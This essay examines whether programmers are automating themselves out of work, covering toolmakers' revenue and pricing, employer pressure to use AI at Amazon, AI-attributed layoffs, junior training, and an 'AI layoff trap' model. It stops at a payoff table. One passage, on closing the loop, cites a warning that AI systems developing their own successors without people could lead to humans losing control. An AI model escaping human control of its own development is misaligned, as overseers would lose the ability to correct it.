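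Suppose ten programmers at a company each spend four hours a week preparing a report. One of them secretly writes a script that does the job. She gains four free hours a week, and demand for programmers doesn't change. If her employer finds the script and gives it to all ten, it saves 40 hours a week, the equivalent of one full-time job. The employer can assign more work or leave a position empty when somebody quits. If a vendor sells the script to 1,000 similar companies, the savings equal 1,000 full-time jobs, and the vendor collects part of the savings through the price it charges.

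An employee who automates a report with a script can keep the saved time only as long as her employer doesn't know how long the report takes. An employer that has bought AI agents for everyone will probably adjust its expectations. Scientific American notes that AI tools don't automatically shorten the workday. For most employed programmers, being faster is likely to mean doing more work, unless they can bargain for shorter hours or higher pay.

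When coding tools save time for programmers who work for themselves, no employer can claim it, though customers may eventually expect lower prices. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 10.5% of respondents were in an organization of one, up from 3.9% a year earlier. The company suggests that agents are helping people build businesses alone, but it also raises the possibility that people who can't find a job are creating their own, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

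### Who is the "self"?

The most serious objection to the self-displacement claim is that it treats millions of people as one person. Goedecke spoke for the whole industry, but very few programmers build coding agents. If toolmakers employed 20,000 developers, an illustrative figure, they would account for 1.2% of the 1.7 million software developer jobs in the United States and a smaller share of the world's developers.

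A developer at an insurance company that buys a coding agent is in much the same position as a bookkeeper whose employer bought payroll software in 1985, and few people would say that bookkeeping displaced itself. The developer shares a job title with the people who made the tool, but has no say in what they build and no claim on the profits. Calling the result self-inflicted makes a transfer from many people to a few sound like a decision they all made. Goedecke's suggestion of cosmic justice is also doubtful, because a junior developer who can't find work in 2026 is unlikely to have grown rich by automating other people's jobs.

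The members of an occupation rarely decide together to automate their work, and this was true in earlier cases too. A small team at IBM wrote the first FORTRAN compiler, while coders at other companies lost the separate job of coding. Most of the machinists who lost work to punched tape had no part in the experiments at MIT.

Software engineering is a cause of its own automation, since programmers well beyond the toolmakers' staff contributed to it. They wrote the public code and answers that the tools learned from, and they bought the tools, recommended them to employers and adapted them to their companies' projects. But someone who answered a question in 2012 had no reason to expect an agent to learn from it, and someone who adopts an agent because every colleague has one is adapting to a situation they couldn't change by refusing.

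The term "self-displacing" is defensible as a description of where programming tools came from. That origin helps explain why the tools improved so quickly, since their makers could see what was wrong with them. But the term is little help in predicting who will lose work, and it is misleading about responsibility, because most of the programmers at risk never worked on coding agents and so could not have stopped them by refusing to build them.

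## What do the makers of coding tools gain?

The companies that make coding agents have a very large stake in them, while most of the programmers whose jobs may be at risk have none. These companies charge customers for the agents' work, use agents to develop their next models faster, and raise money from investors who expect agents to take on much of the world's office work. Only some of these gains depend on there being fewer programmers.

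### What customers pay

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish its accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months. But Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, even after paying to train new models. Third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, according to news coverage that Tsai (2026) collected in *Anthropic S-1*.

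These figures cover everything Anthropic sells, but programmers appear to be its heaviest users. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, found in the prospectus that people on the company's Enterprise plan who don't write code average less than $75 a month. Willison (2026), who calls himself a moderately heavy user, estimated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that a month of his Claude Code use would have cost about $1,200 at list prices. He paid $100 on an individual subscription, but large companies no longer get that kind of discount.

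At $1,200 a month, an agent costs $14,400 a year. The median US software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, so an employer recovers the cost if the agent makes that developer roughly 11% more productive. Few other office workers are both so well paid and so quick to adopt AI. Willison contrasts developers with ChatGPT users, of whom only about one in eighteen had a paid consumer subscription in February 2026.

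The number of customers that spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). About 250 of them spend more than $10 million, according to Huxiu's Chinese analysis of the prospectus, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

### Seats and tokens

Software companies have usually charged businesses by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each person who uses the product. That works well for a tool whose costs hardly change with use. But an agent uses computing power on every request, so a toolmaker that charges a flat fee pays more when the agent does more, without earning more.

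Toolmakers have therefore moved their business customers to paying by the token. Willison reports that in August 2025, a seat on Anthropic's Enterprise plan included enough use for a typical workday. The company later began charging $20 a month per seat plus the list price of every token, a change that a spokesperson said happened in November 2025. Willison also reports that OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. According to Huxiu, Anthropic earned about $13.1 billion from usage-based charges in the first half of 2026, or 80% of its revenue.

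The two kinds of pricing give a toolmaker different interests in how many programmers its customers employ. Suppose a company has 100 programmers. One toolmaker charges it $100 a month per seat. Another charges by use, and each programmer's agents start out using $500 worth of tokens a month. The table shows what each toolmaker would earn in a year.

| What the company does | Programmers | Charging by the seat | Charging by use |
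|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Gives agents twice as much work and keeps everyone | 100 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Gives agents twice as much work and cuts 40 programmers | 60 | $72,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cuts 40 programmers and orders less software | 60 | $72,000 | $360,000 |

A toolmaker that charges by the seat loses 40% of its revenue from a customer that cuts 40 of its 100 programmers. One that charges by use loses nothing if agents take over their work, but loses a lot if nobody does it. Under Anthropic's current mix of seat and usage charges, those 40 seats would bring in only $9,600 a year, so Anthropic has little direct financial interest in whether the programmers stay.

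Usage pricing also lets customers see what they spend on the tools. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". To keep a customer who is worried about costs, a toolmaker has to show what the spending achieved, and a smaller payroll is easier to measure than better software. Usage pricing may therefore lead toolmakers to advertise savings on staff, even though their own revenue doesn't depend on those savings.

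Better agents can also reduce what customers pay per task, in which case the toolmaker earns less unless customers order many more tasks. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who spent $100 on 100 tasks would now spend $60, and would have to order about 167 tasks for Anthropic to earn $100 again.

### Closing the loop

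Much of AI research is programming. Researchers write code to prepare training data, run experiments and test the resulting models. If a model can do some of that work, its makers can build the next model sooner, and the next model can do more of the work. "Closing the loop" means extending this automation until models carry out the whole cycle. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes the end point, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

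In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets closing the loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Sales figures help explain the urgency. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, which would be over $13 billion. Customers move to a better model within weeks or months, so a company that falls half a year behind could lose most of its sales.

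But faster programming shortens only part of the cycle. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, and researchers spend 6 of them programming and 6 waiting for experiments and training runs. If an agent halves the programming time, the total falls to 9 months. Halving it again brings the total to 7.5. The total can't fall below 6 months unless agents also find ways to learn more from fewer or smaller experiments. To automate the whole cycle, a company would have to automate the choice of experiments as well as the code.

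In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced internal goals of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that the company might "totally fail". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met the first goal and kept the date for the second, though in October its agents completed without help fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given.

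A toolmaker with this motive would want a good coding agent even if it never sold one, and would want to automate its own engineers' tasks before anyone else's. It would not necessarily employ fewer engineers, since a company racing its competitors can use the saved time to run more experiments, as long as it has enough computers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and the company's cofounder Jack Clark, warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. It also called for a way to pause development worldwide and let outsiders verify the pause. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, so unless its rivals agree to stop too, it still has a commercial reason to automate its own research.

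### Copilots and the market for labor

GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". The name suggested that programmers would keep their jobs, since a copilot assists a pilot who stays in command. In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin as "the first AI software engineer", which sounds like a replacement, although in the same announcement Cognition called it a "teammate" that would free engineers for more interesting problems. In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the term "Virtual Collaborators" for AI systems that do complex work alongside people.

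In the prospectus, Anthropic also estimates that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. That figure measures what people's work produces, and a company would have little reason to show it to investors if it expected to sell only aids for programmers.

A rough calculation shows why the larger market matters. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on November 19, which is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors eventually valued it at five times its annual revenue, which would still be generous for a mature company, it would need $350 billion a year to be worth as much. Software developers in the United States earn roughly $230 billion a year in total, based on 1.7 million jobs at the median wage. Anthropic would therefore fall short even if it took in all of their pay, but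 $350 billion is less than 1% of $40 trillion.

Lorica objects that the value of knowledge work does not equal the revenue AI companies can earn from it. An agent might use $10 of computing power to do a job worth $1,000 to a customer. If three rival agents can do the job equally well, competition may push the price close to $10, leaving the customer with most of the value. Lorica expects prices to fall as cheaper alternatives improve, including models that customers can run themselves.

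Toolmakers gain when investors believe that AI will replace a lot of labor, whether or not it does. An economist interviewed by Platformer suspected that some of the talk about AI and jobs comes from being "a little high on your own supply" when selling a technology. The suspicion is reasonable, but a forecast can serve its author's interests and still be right. Warnings of mass unemployment also hurt the people who make them by inviting regulation and alarming the programmers who choose the tools. We can learn more from how the forecasts turned out than from the forecasters' motives.

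### Toolmakers' forecasts so far

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months, by March 2026.

That October, Amodei said the 90% forecast had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. The company's later figures make this doubtful, except perhaps for some teams. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude's share of merged code at still "more than 80%" in May 2026. AI wrote a smaller share of code outside the AI companies, and the web developers in Greif's 2026 survey put it at 54%.

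So Amodei's forecast was too early by about eight months or more at his own company, and by longer elsewhere. But anybody who dismissed it as salesmanship was further off, because Claude's share of the code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% fifteen months later.

Other forecasts are harder to score. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Willison says agents could reliably do useful work starting with the models of November 2025. By that account, Zuckerberg was about right if a mid-level engineer is someone who writes code when asked, but wrong if the job includes working with the rest of the company. OpenAI produced its research intern on schedule, but it set the standard and judged the result itself. Cherny's prediction that the title "software engineer"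 would "start to" go away by the end of 2026 is so vague that almost any outcome would fit it.

None of these forecasts is about how many programmers employers will want. In March 2025 Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, although he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually. In October he said that a company where Claude wrote 90% of the code might need just as many engineers or more. He was gloomier about young workers, telling Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

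### Mechanize

Mechanize, a startup that Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded in 2025, is unusually direct about its aim to fully automate software engineering and eventually all work. It builds training environments, which are simulated jobs with automatic scoring, for the companies that train models. It doesn't sell an agent itself.

In "replication training", one of Mechanize's proposals, a model receives a detailed specification of existing software and has to rebuild it. A program then runs the original and the copy on the same inputs and scores the copy by how often the results match. Because so much software already exists, Mechanize expects to create many long and difficult tasks this way without paying people to grade the answers. The method trains a model to build what a specification describes but teaches it much less about deciding what the specification should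 contain. Mechanize hopes to cover that with other environments that include unclear goals, interruptions and coordination with colleagues.

The founders give a commercial reason first. When they announced the company, they wrote that workers worldwide earn around $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large". They also argue that full automation would make people far richer, because an economy that can add workers by building computers could grow much faster than one that must wait for children to grow up. Barnett told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that the gain to society would outweigh the harm to people who lost their jobs.

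They also argue that nobody can prevent automation. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares technology to a tree whose branches people discover in an order they don't control. It notes that inventors have often reached the same invention independently at about the same time, and argues that any country that refused to automate would fall behind those that automated. On this view, the only choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do it.

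The two arguments fit together poorly. If automation will arrive anyway, Mechanize can change only its timing. Speeding it up by two years would bring the wealth sooner, but programmers would have two years less to retrain and governments two years less to decide how to share the gains. The founders can't take credit for the earlier benefits while treating the earlier losses as inevitable. Even if their claim about total wealth is correct, many programmers could end up poorer, because nothing in the argument ensures that the people who lose their wages own any of the computers.

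Mechanize still needs programmers for now. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000 to build its environments.

### More computing or fewer programmers?

Toolmakers have good reasons to want programmers to do well. Programmers choose many of the tools and give the agents most of their tasks. Toolmakers also compete to hire them. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and was still hiring, although Lorica reports that its annual revenue per employee had risen in a year from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. Many of the open jobs are not for programmers. When Willison sorted the open positions at Anthropic and OpenAI in May, about 27% of Anthropic's and 33% of OpenAI's were in sales and support for business customers.

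Toolmakers profit most when the world produces more software, so they would much rather have customers who start new projects than customers who finish existing ones with fewer staff. Lorica calls coding an "expansive activity" because companies may respond to cheaper software by building more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* answers "probably a lot", though perhaps not the kinds that have made money so far.

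Anthropic's contracts give it the same incentive. Tully counts $630 billion in deals for computing capacity, and the company can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. If it pays that evenly over ten years, it owes $44 billion a year whether or not customers use the machines. By comparison, it earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It has to sell an enormous amount of computing, and a customer's layoffs help only if the customer spends the savings on agents. IBM had a comparable interest in the 1950s, when it developed FORTRAN partly to make its computers cheaper to use.

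Toolmakers therefore have an incentive to sell more computing. This conflicts with programmers' interests in two situations. The first is when a company has a fixed software budget. An extra $600,000 for tokens then has to come out of other spending, and it equals the pay of four or five developers at the median wage. Developers could lose their jobs even if the toolmaker doesn't want anyone dismissed. If the budget grows because each project now returns more, the company can pay for both tokens and developers.

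The second arises when agents no longer need programmers to direct them. As long as programmers have to set the tasks and check the results, a toolmaker loses some token use with every programmer who leaves, so it has a reason to keep programmers employed. That reason weakens as agents work longer without supervision, and it disappears for work that other employees can give to an agent themselves. Anthropic already sells those employees a product, Claude Cowork, which the company describes, in a quote reported by Rijo, as an agent where "the underlying code is abstracted away". If an accountant uses it to build a report that a programmer would once have written, Anthropic still sells the tokens.

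Anthropic's legal form adds a weak constraint. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. Programmers who lose work to Claude seem to qualify. But the company only has to balance their interests against those of shareholders, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

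## What do employers want from coding tools?

Employers buy most of the work that coding agents do, and they decide what to do with the time the agents save. They can order more software, employ fewer programmers or expect more from the ones they have. Programmers and managers argued about these choices long before AI. In the 1970s, they disagreed about whether managers liked new programming methods because the methods made programmers cheaper and easier to replace.

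### The deskilling thesis

The sociologist Philip Kraft argued in *Programmers and Managers* (1977) that managers were deskilling programming, which means dividing and simplifying the work so that less skilled, lower-paid and more easily replaced people could do it. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, agreed in *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979). Both had interviewed programmers and their managers.

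Their main example was structured programming. Programmers had been free to make a program jump from any line to any other, and the new method restricted them to a few standard patterns, such as loops and branches. Suppose a payroll program contains 300 jumps and only its author can follow them. She can ask for a large raise, because nobody else can safely change the overtime rule. If she has to use the standard patterns, a colleague can take over the program in a few weeks. The company gets a more reliable program and can replace her more easily.

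Kraft thought managers cared mainly about that second benefit. He made the same argument against ready-made modules, which left programmers less to write, and against teams in which one chief programmer directed the others. He admitted that the inventors of these methods had not meant to deskill anyone. He was astonished at how readily programmers accepted their managers' view of the changes.

Many managers wanted to depend less on programmers. Nathan Ensmenger's *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* quotes late-1960s reports in which the consulting firm McKinsey blamed unprofitable computer departments on executives who had "abdicated control" to technicians. IBM advertised its language PL/1 by asking whether a "young girl with no previous programming experience" could write both business and scientific programs with it. The advertisement promised programmers a brighter future, but Ensmenger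 points out that it also offered employers a cheap solution to the labor shortage.

Robert Glass, a programmer and columnist, replied to Kraft and Greenbaum about three decades later in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*. He argued that most of their forecasts had failed. Object-oriented programming had replaced structured programming, and nobody accused it of deskilling anyone. Software had become more complex, and maintenance, which was supposed to be easy for managers to control, was still "untamed". But Glass conceded part of the charge about motives, because he thought managers backed formal methodologies, then and later, to gain more control over programming.

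Glass was wrong that structured programming had largely disappeared. Nearly every modern language includes its loops and branches, and programmers use them without feeling degraded. This is also evidence against Kraft. A method can make each programmer easier to replace without making programmers cheaper as a group, because the colleague who takes over the payroll program still has to be a programmer.

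Programmers' pay and autonomy held up well. Ensmenger writes that programming began as low-status clerical work and became one of the best-paid white-collar occupations, and that programmers in the 1960s extended their autonomy while managers were trying to reduce it. The sociologist Enid Mumford wrote in 1971 that data processing had not accepted the "job simplifiers". Her remark predates what Kraft observed later in the decade, so it can't rebut him, but in 2003 Ensmenger still described programming as "distinctively craft-oriented".

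The ENIAC project, which built one of the first electronic computers in the 1940s, suggests why simplification was so hard. Its leaders planned to have scientists design each calculation while low-status coders, nearly all of them women, wrote it out for the machine. But the coders often had to go back to the mathematics to finish the code, and they came to know the machine well enough to diagnose its faults. The leaders couldn't separate thinking from writing as they had assumed they could. A coding agent can do the writing and some of the thinking, so an employer might now succeed where those earlier attempts failed.

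### The pace of work at Amazon

*Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* connects AI tools to Taylorism, the system of factory management named after the engineer Frederick Taylor. The essay reduces Taylorism to two principles, measuring everything and separating thinking from doing. It adds that software engineers themselves wanted to industrialize their field. At the 1968 NATO conference that popularized the term "software engineering", Douglas McIlroy called for mass-produced software parts that programmers could order from a catalog.

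The best-documented recent case is Amazon, although the evidence comes from a few employees who chose to talk to reporters. *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (2025) reproduces a *New York Times* report based on interviews with Amazon engineers. Three said that managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. One said his team had shrunk by about half in a year but still had to produce roughly the same amount of code. Another said that features that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within days, which was possible only by using AI and holding fewer meetings to gather feedback and discuss alternatives. A colleague reported more modest gains.

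Suppose a feature used to take 15 working days: 8 for coding, 4 for discussion and 3 for checking. If AI cuts the coding to 2 days, the feature takes 9 days. A manager who has heard that AI makes engineers three times as fast may set a deadline of 5 days. To meet it, the engineers have to cut 4 days from discussion and checking. The feature is finished on time, so the AI appears to have done what the manager expected.

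Lawrence Katz, a Harvard labor economist, told the *Times* that programmers used to have a lot of slack because nobody could monitor a complicated project that might take one month or two. He said employers can now monitor all of it. The engineers compared their situation to Amazon's warehouses, where robots bring the shelves to the workers. Amazon hired hundreds of thousands more warehouse workers after introducing the robots, but each worker now picks hundreds of items an hour instead of dozens. Employment can grow while workers lose control of their pace, and counting only jobs does not measure that loss.

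Amazon said it regularly reviews whether teams have enough staff and sees AI as a way to augment engineers' expertise. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that AI saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years on upgrades to old software, and TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* also reports his estimate of $260 million a year in efficiency gains. At the US median wage for developers, 4,500 years of work would cost about $600 million. But Amazon saved that much only if it would otherwise have paid people to do all the upgrades, and companies often leave old software alone for years because upgrading it is tedious and expensive.

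### When employers require AI

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-store company Shopify, told employees that using AI was "a baseline expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Employers have some reason to push AI use, because an engineer who expects to be given more work for finishing faster has little incentive to spend weeks learning a new tool, even if the company would benefit.

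For *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen current and former Amazon employees, who described strong pressure to use AI. Managers had dashboards that showed how often each person used it, and some aimed to have at least 80% of their team using it every week. Promotion documents included a question about how the candidate had used AI. Amazon says it doesn't require employees to use AI or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations.

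Several of these employees thought the pressure wasted time. One said that a colleague had reported saving a week on a feature with an AI agent, but that reviewers had then left dozens of comments about basic mistakes in the code. If there were 40 comments and each took an hour to write and resolve, the team lost the week it had saved. The colleague's estimate counted only the colleague's own time. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the signatories objected to the company's approach to AI because of its effects on democracy, jobs and the environment.

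By May 2026, some Amazon employees were running AI on unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using it more, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). On a usage dashboard, an engineer who fixes a bug with $5 of tokens ranks below one who spends $500 on summaries nobody reads.

Amazon changed its guidance in October. In a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" and said the company should judge engineers by long-term results. Terkowitz also said that the counts still "correlate well" with results, but this doesn't show that more AI use causes better results, since the most productive engineers may have more work to give an agent. The correlation should also weaken once managers reward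 use, because people can raise their token count without doing anything useful.

*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a better idea from the same memo, which encourages managers to find out why their lightest users avoid AI and whether their heaviest users produce correspondingly more. The memo says engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work should document why, and calls this "a finding, not a failing". Shopify has had second thoughts too. In September 2026 Lütke complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that make more work for colleagues.

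### What an agent costs beside an engineer

An employer deciding how much AI to buy has to compare its cost with the cost of the people who use it. The median US developer is paid $133,000 a year. Adding an assumed 40% for benefits, payroll taxes, equipment and office space brings the annual cost to about $186,000.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's November report on agents in its own laboratory, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to $552,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

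| | Cost per year | Compared with a median developer's full cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI for a moderately heavy user (Willison's estimate) | $14,400 | 8% |
| A median US developer, with overhead | $186,000 | 100% |
| AI for OpenAI's median researcher | $552,000 | 297% |
| AI at OpenAI's highest reported daily rate, all year | $5.3 million | 2,844% |

An employer that spent $552,000 on AI for a median developer would need that developer to do the work of four people, since it could have hired three more for about the same money.

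OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to what other employers would spend. The company pays for the computers that run its models rather than the list price, though it also gives up what it could have earned by renting that capacity to customers. Its researchers are also much more expensive than a median developer. If one costs $2 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, a productivity gain of 28% would cover $552,000 of AI. A laboratory can also earn billions of dollars by releasing a model a few months before its rivals, far more than an insurer would earn by finishing a claims system a few months early.

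Other employers can lose control of their spending. Osmonbekov repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. At Willison's rate of $1,200 a month, that would cover about 417,000 programmers. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It also reports that an index of token prices fell from over $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. At those prices, the monthly bill for a billion tokens would have fallen from about $2,000 to $990. Token costs could then exceed a developer's salary only if agents used far more tokens, and an employer would presumably pay for that only if the agents replaced or produced a lot of work.

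A former Amazon product manager told Bansal that if a company says it has automated two hours of somebody's job, it has to "convert that into savings on that job title". For 100 engineers, two hours out of a 40-hour week adds up to five full-time jobs, or $930,000 a year at the full cost above. The company saves that money only if it employs five fewer engineers.

### Layoffs in the name of AI

Some employers say they have already cut jobs because of AI. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* accuses them of AI washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts that mainly have other causes, and examines three cases from 2026.

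In February the payments company Block announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller and flatter teams, and cited the improvement in models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who left Block despite being offered a 75% raise to stay wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

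In April, Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said AI was the main reason and that AI generated 65% of the company's new code. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had just campaigned for cost cuts. About 150 of the lost jobs, in various roles, were in the augmented-reality division. If AI had been the main cause, the cuts should have fallen on programmers and similar workers across the company.

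Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News reports linked the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and coordinating roles. If he was telling the truth, the press wrongly attributed the cuts to AI.

The evidence of AI washing is strongest for Snap. At Block, overhiring and AI may both have contributed to the layoffs. A company that triples its staff and then cuts 40% still has 1.8 times as many people as it started with, so the layoffs could be largely a correction. But a struggling company has to decide how many people it can manage without, and Dorsey's belief in AI may have raised that number. We can't infer what Dorsey believed from one employee's account of her productivity.

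That distinction matters for interpreting a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, which the essay also cites. In the survey, 21% said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. The essay treats this gap as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI. That may be right, but executives who cut jobs because they sincerely expect AI to do the work aren't AI washing. They are cutting jobs because of AI, or at least a forecast about it, and the jobs may return if the forecast is wrong.

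Employers can also cut jobs to pay for AI. Bansal reports that Pinterest and Autodesk said their recent layoffs were partly meant to move money into AI, and that Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 after laying off 30,000 people in four months. Engineers can lose their jobs because of AI in this way even if no agent can do their work.

### What companies tell the state

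New York requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 it added a checkbox for companies to report that AI or automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none checked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had checked it, for layoffs affecting 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by the notices, or roughly 0.2%.

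These filings are strong evidence that employers are unwilling to tell New York State that AI caused layoffs, but weaker evidence that it didn't. Citing AI makes a layoff sound like progress to shareholders, but citing it on a government form could attract journalists, lawsuits or politicians who want to tax automation. The cause of a layoff is also often a matter of judgment. Suppose a company loses a big customer and has to cut 100 jobs, but cuts 130 because it expects AI to do the work of the other 30. Its lawyers can reasonably leave the AI box unchecked, since the lost customer caused most of the cuts.

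The notices also leave out companies that cut hiring instead of laying people off. An employer that moves money from salaries to data centers may not consider AI a cause of its layoffs.

Companies have a motive to exaggerate AI's role to investors and to play it down to officials and staff, so its actual role is probably somewhere between what they announce and the 0.2% figure. Amazon has done some of both. In June 2025 Jassy told employees that gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but he later said AI did not drive Amazon's layoffs. A résumé website's survey, also cited in the essay, is more direct evidence of exaggeration. In it, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than citing financial trouble.

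### Who trains the next engineers?

An employer's decision can make sense for that company and still leave all employers worse off. Training is an example. Suppose a company spends $80,000 more on a junior engineer over two years than the engineer's work is worth, and the engineer is then worth $50,000 a year more than the salary. If the engineer stays three more years, the company earns $150,000 and comes out $70,000 ahead. If a rival hires the engineer right after the training, the company loses $80,000 and the rival gets the $150,000 without paying for the training. If those are the only two outcomes, training is profitable only when the company has a better than 53% chance of keeping the engineer.

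Juniors used to cover part of the cost of their training by fixing small faults and writing simple tests. If an agent now does those jobs for a few dollars, the net cost of training might rise from $80,000 to $140,000. Training would then pay off only if the chance of keeping the engineer were above 93%, and few employers can count on that. Most would do better to stop training juniors and hire experienced engineers from companies that still train them. If all employers do this, they will eventually run short of experienced engineers.

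Agents may also make training less effective. One Amazon engineer in *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* worried that automating tests and design memos would deprive juniors of the knowledge they need for promotion, because that tedious work had forced engineers to think hard about their code. Harper Reed, a programmer and former chief technology officer of Barack Obama's reelection campaign, replied that engineers no longer need to understand their code as deeply to make sure it works, just as nobody in a car factory measures every angle by hand. His comparison has the same problem as the one between agents and compilers, because someone still has to know what the program should do.

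A shortage would partly correct itself, because higher pay for experienced engineers would make training worthwhile again. But the correction would be slow, since an engineer who starts in 2031 can't have ten years of experience before 2041. Juniors could also accept lower pay in return for training, if they can afford to. Some employers may be betting that agents will do senior engineers' work before a shortage arrives, which would make the training a waste. If they are wrong, companies that did train juniors will bear part of the cost, because other employers will try to hire their engineers.

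### The AI layoff trap

Companies may also automate more than is good for them as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a mathematical model of this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces workers with AI reduces spending on its own products and on its rivals'. It keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales.

Suppose seven identical companies pay each worker $100,000 a year, and AI can do the same job for $30,000, saving $70,000 per worker. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and they would have spent half of the $70,000 they don't recover on the seven companies' products. Replacing one worker reduces the companies' combined sales by $35,000, but the company that replaced the worker loses only a seventh of that, or $5,000.

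Some jobs are harder to automate than others. In the model, the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. A company keeps automating until that cost equals its own gain, which is $70,000 − $5,000 = $65,000, so it automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven companies could make a binding agreement, they would count the full $35,000 in lost sales and stop at 35%. The general formula for the difference is

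excess automation = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

where *ℓ* is the spending lost per displaced worker, *N* is the number of companies and *k* measures how quickly the cost of fitting in AI rises. Here that is $35,000 × 6/7 ÷ $100,000, or 30 percentage points. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so its excess is zero. More competition makes the excess larger.

The table shows how one company's yearly profit, per original job, compares with its profit if nobody automated.

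| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This company automates 35% | +$6,125 | −$2,875 |
| This company automates 65% | +$10,625 | +$1,625 |

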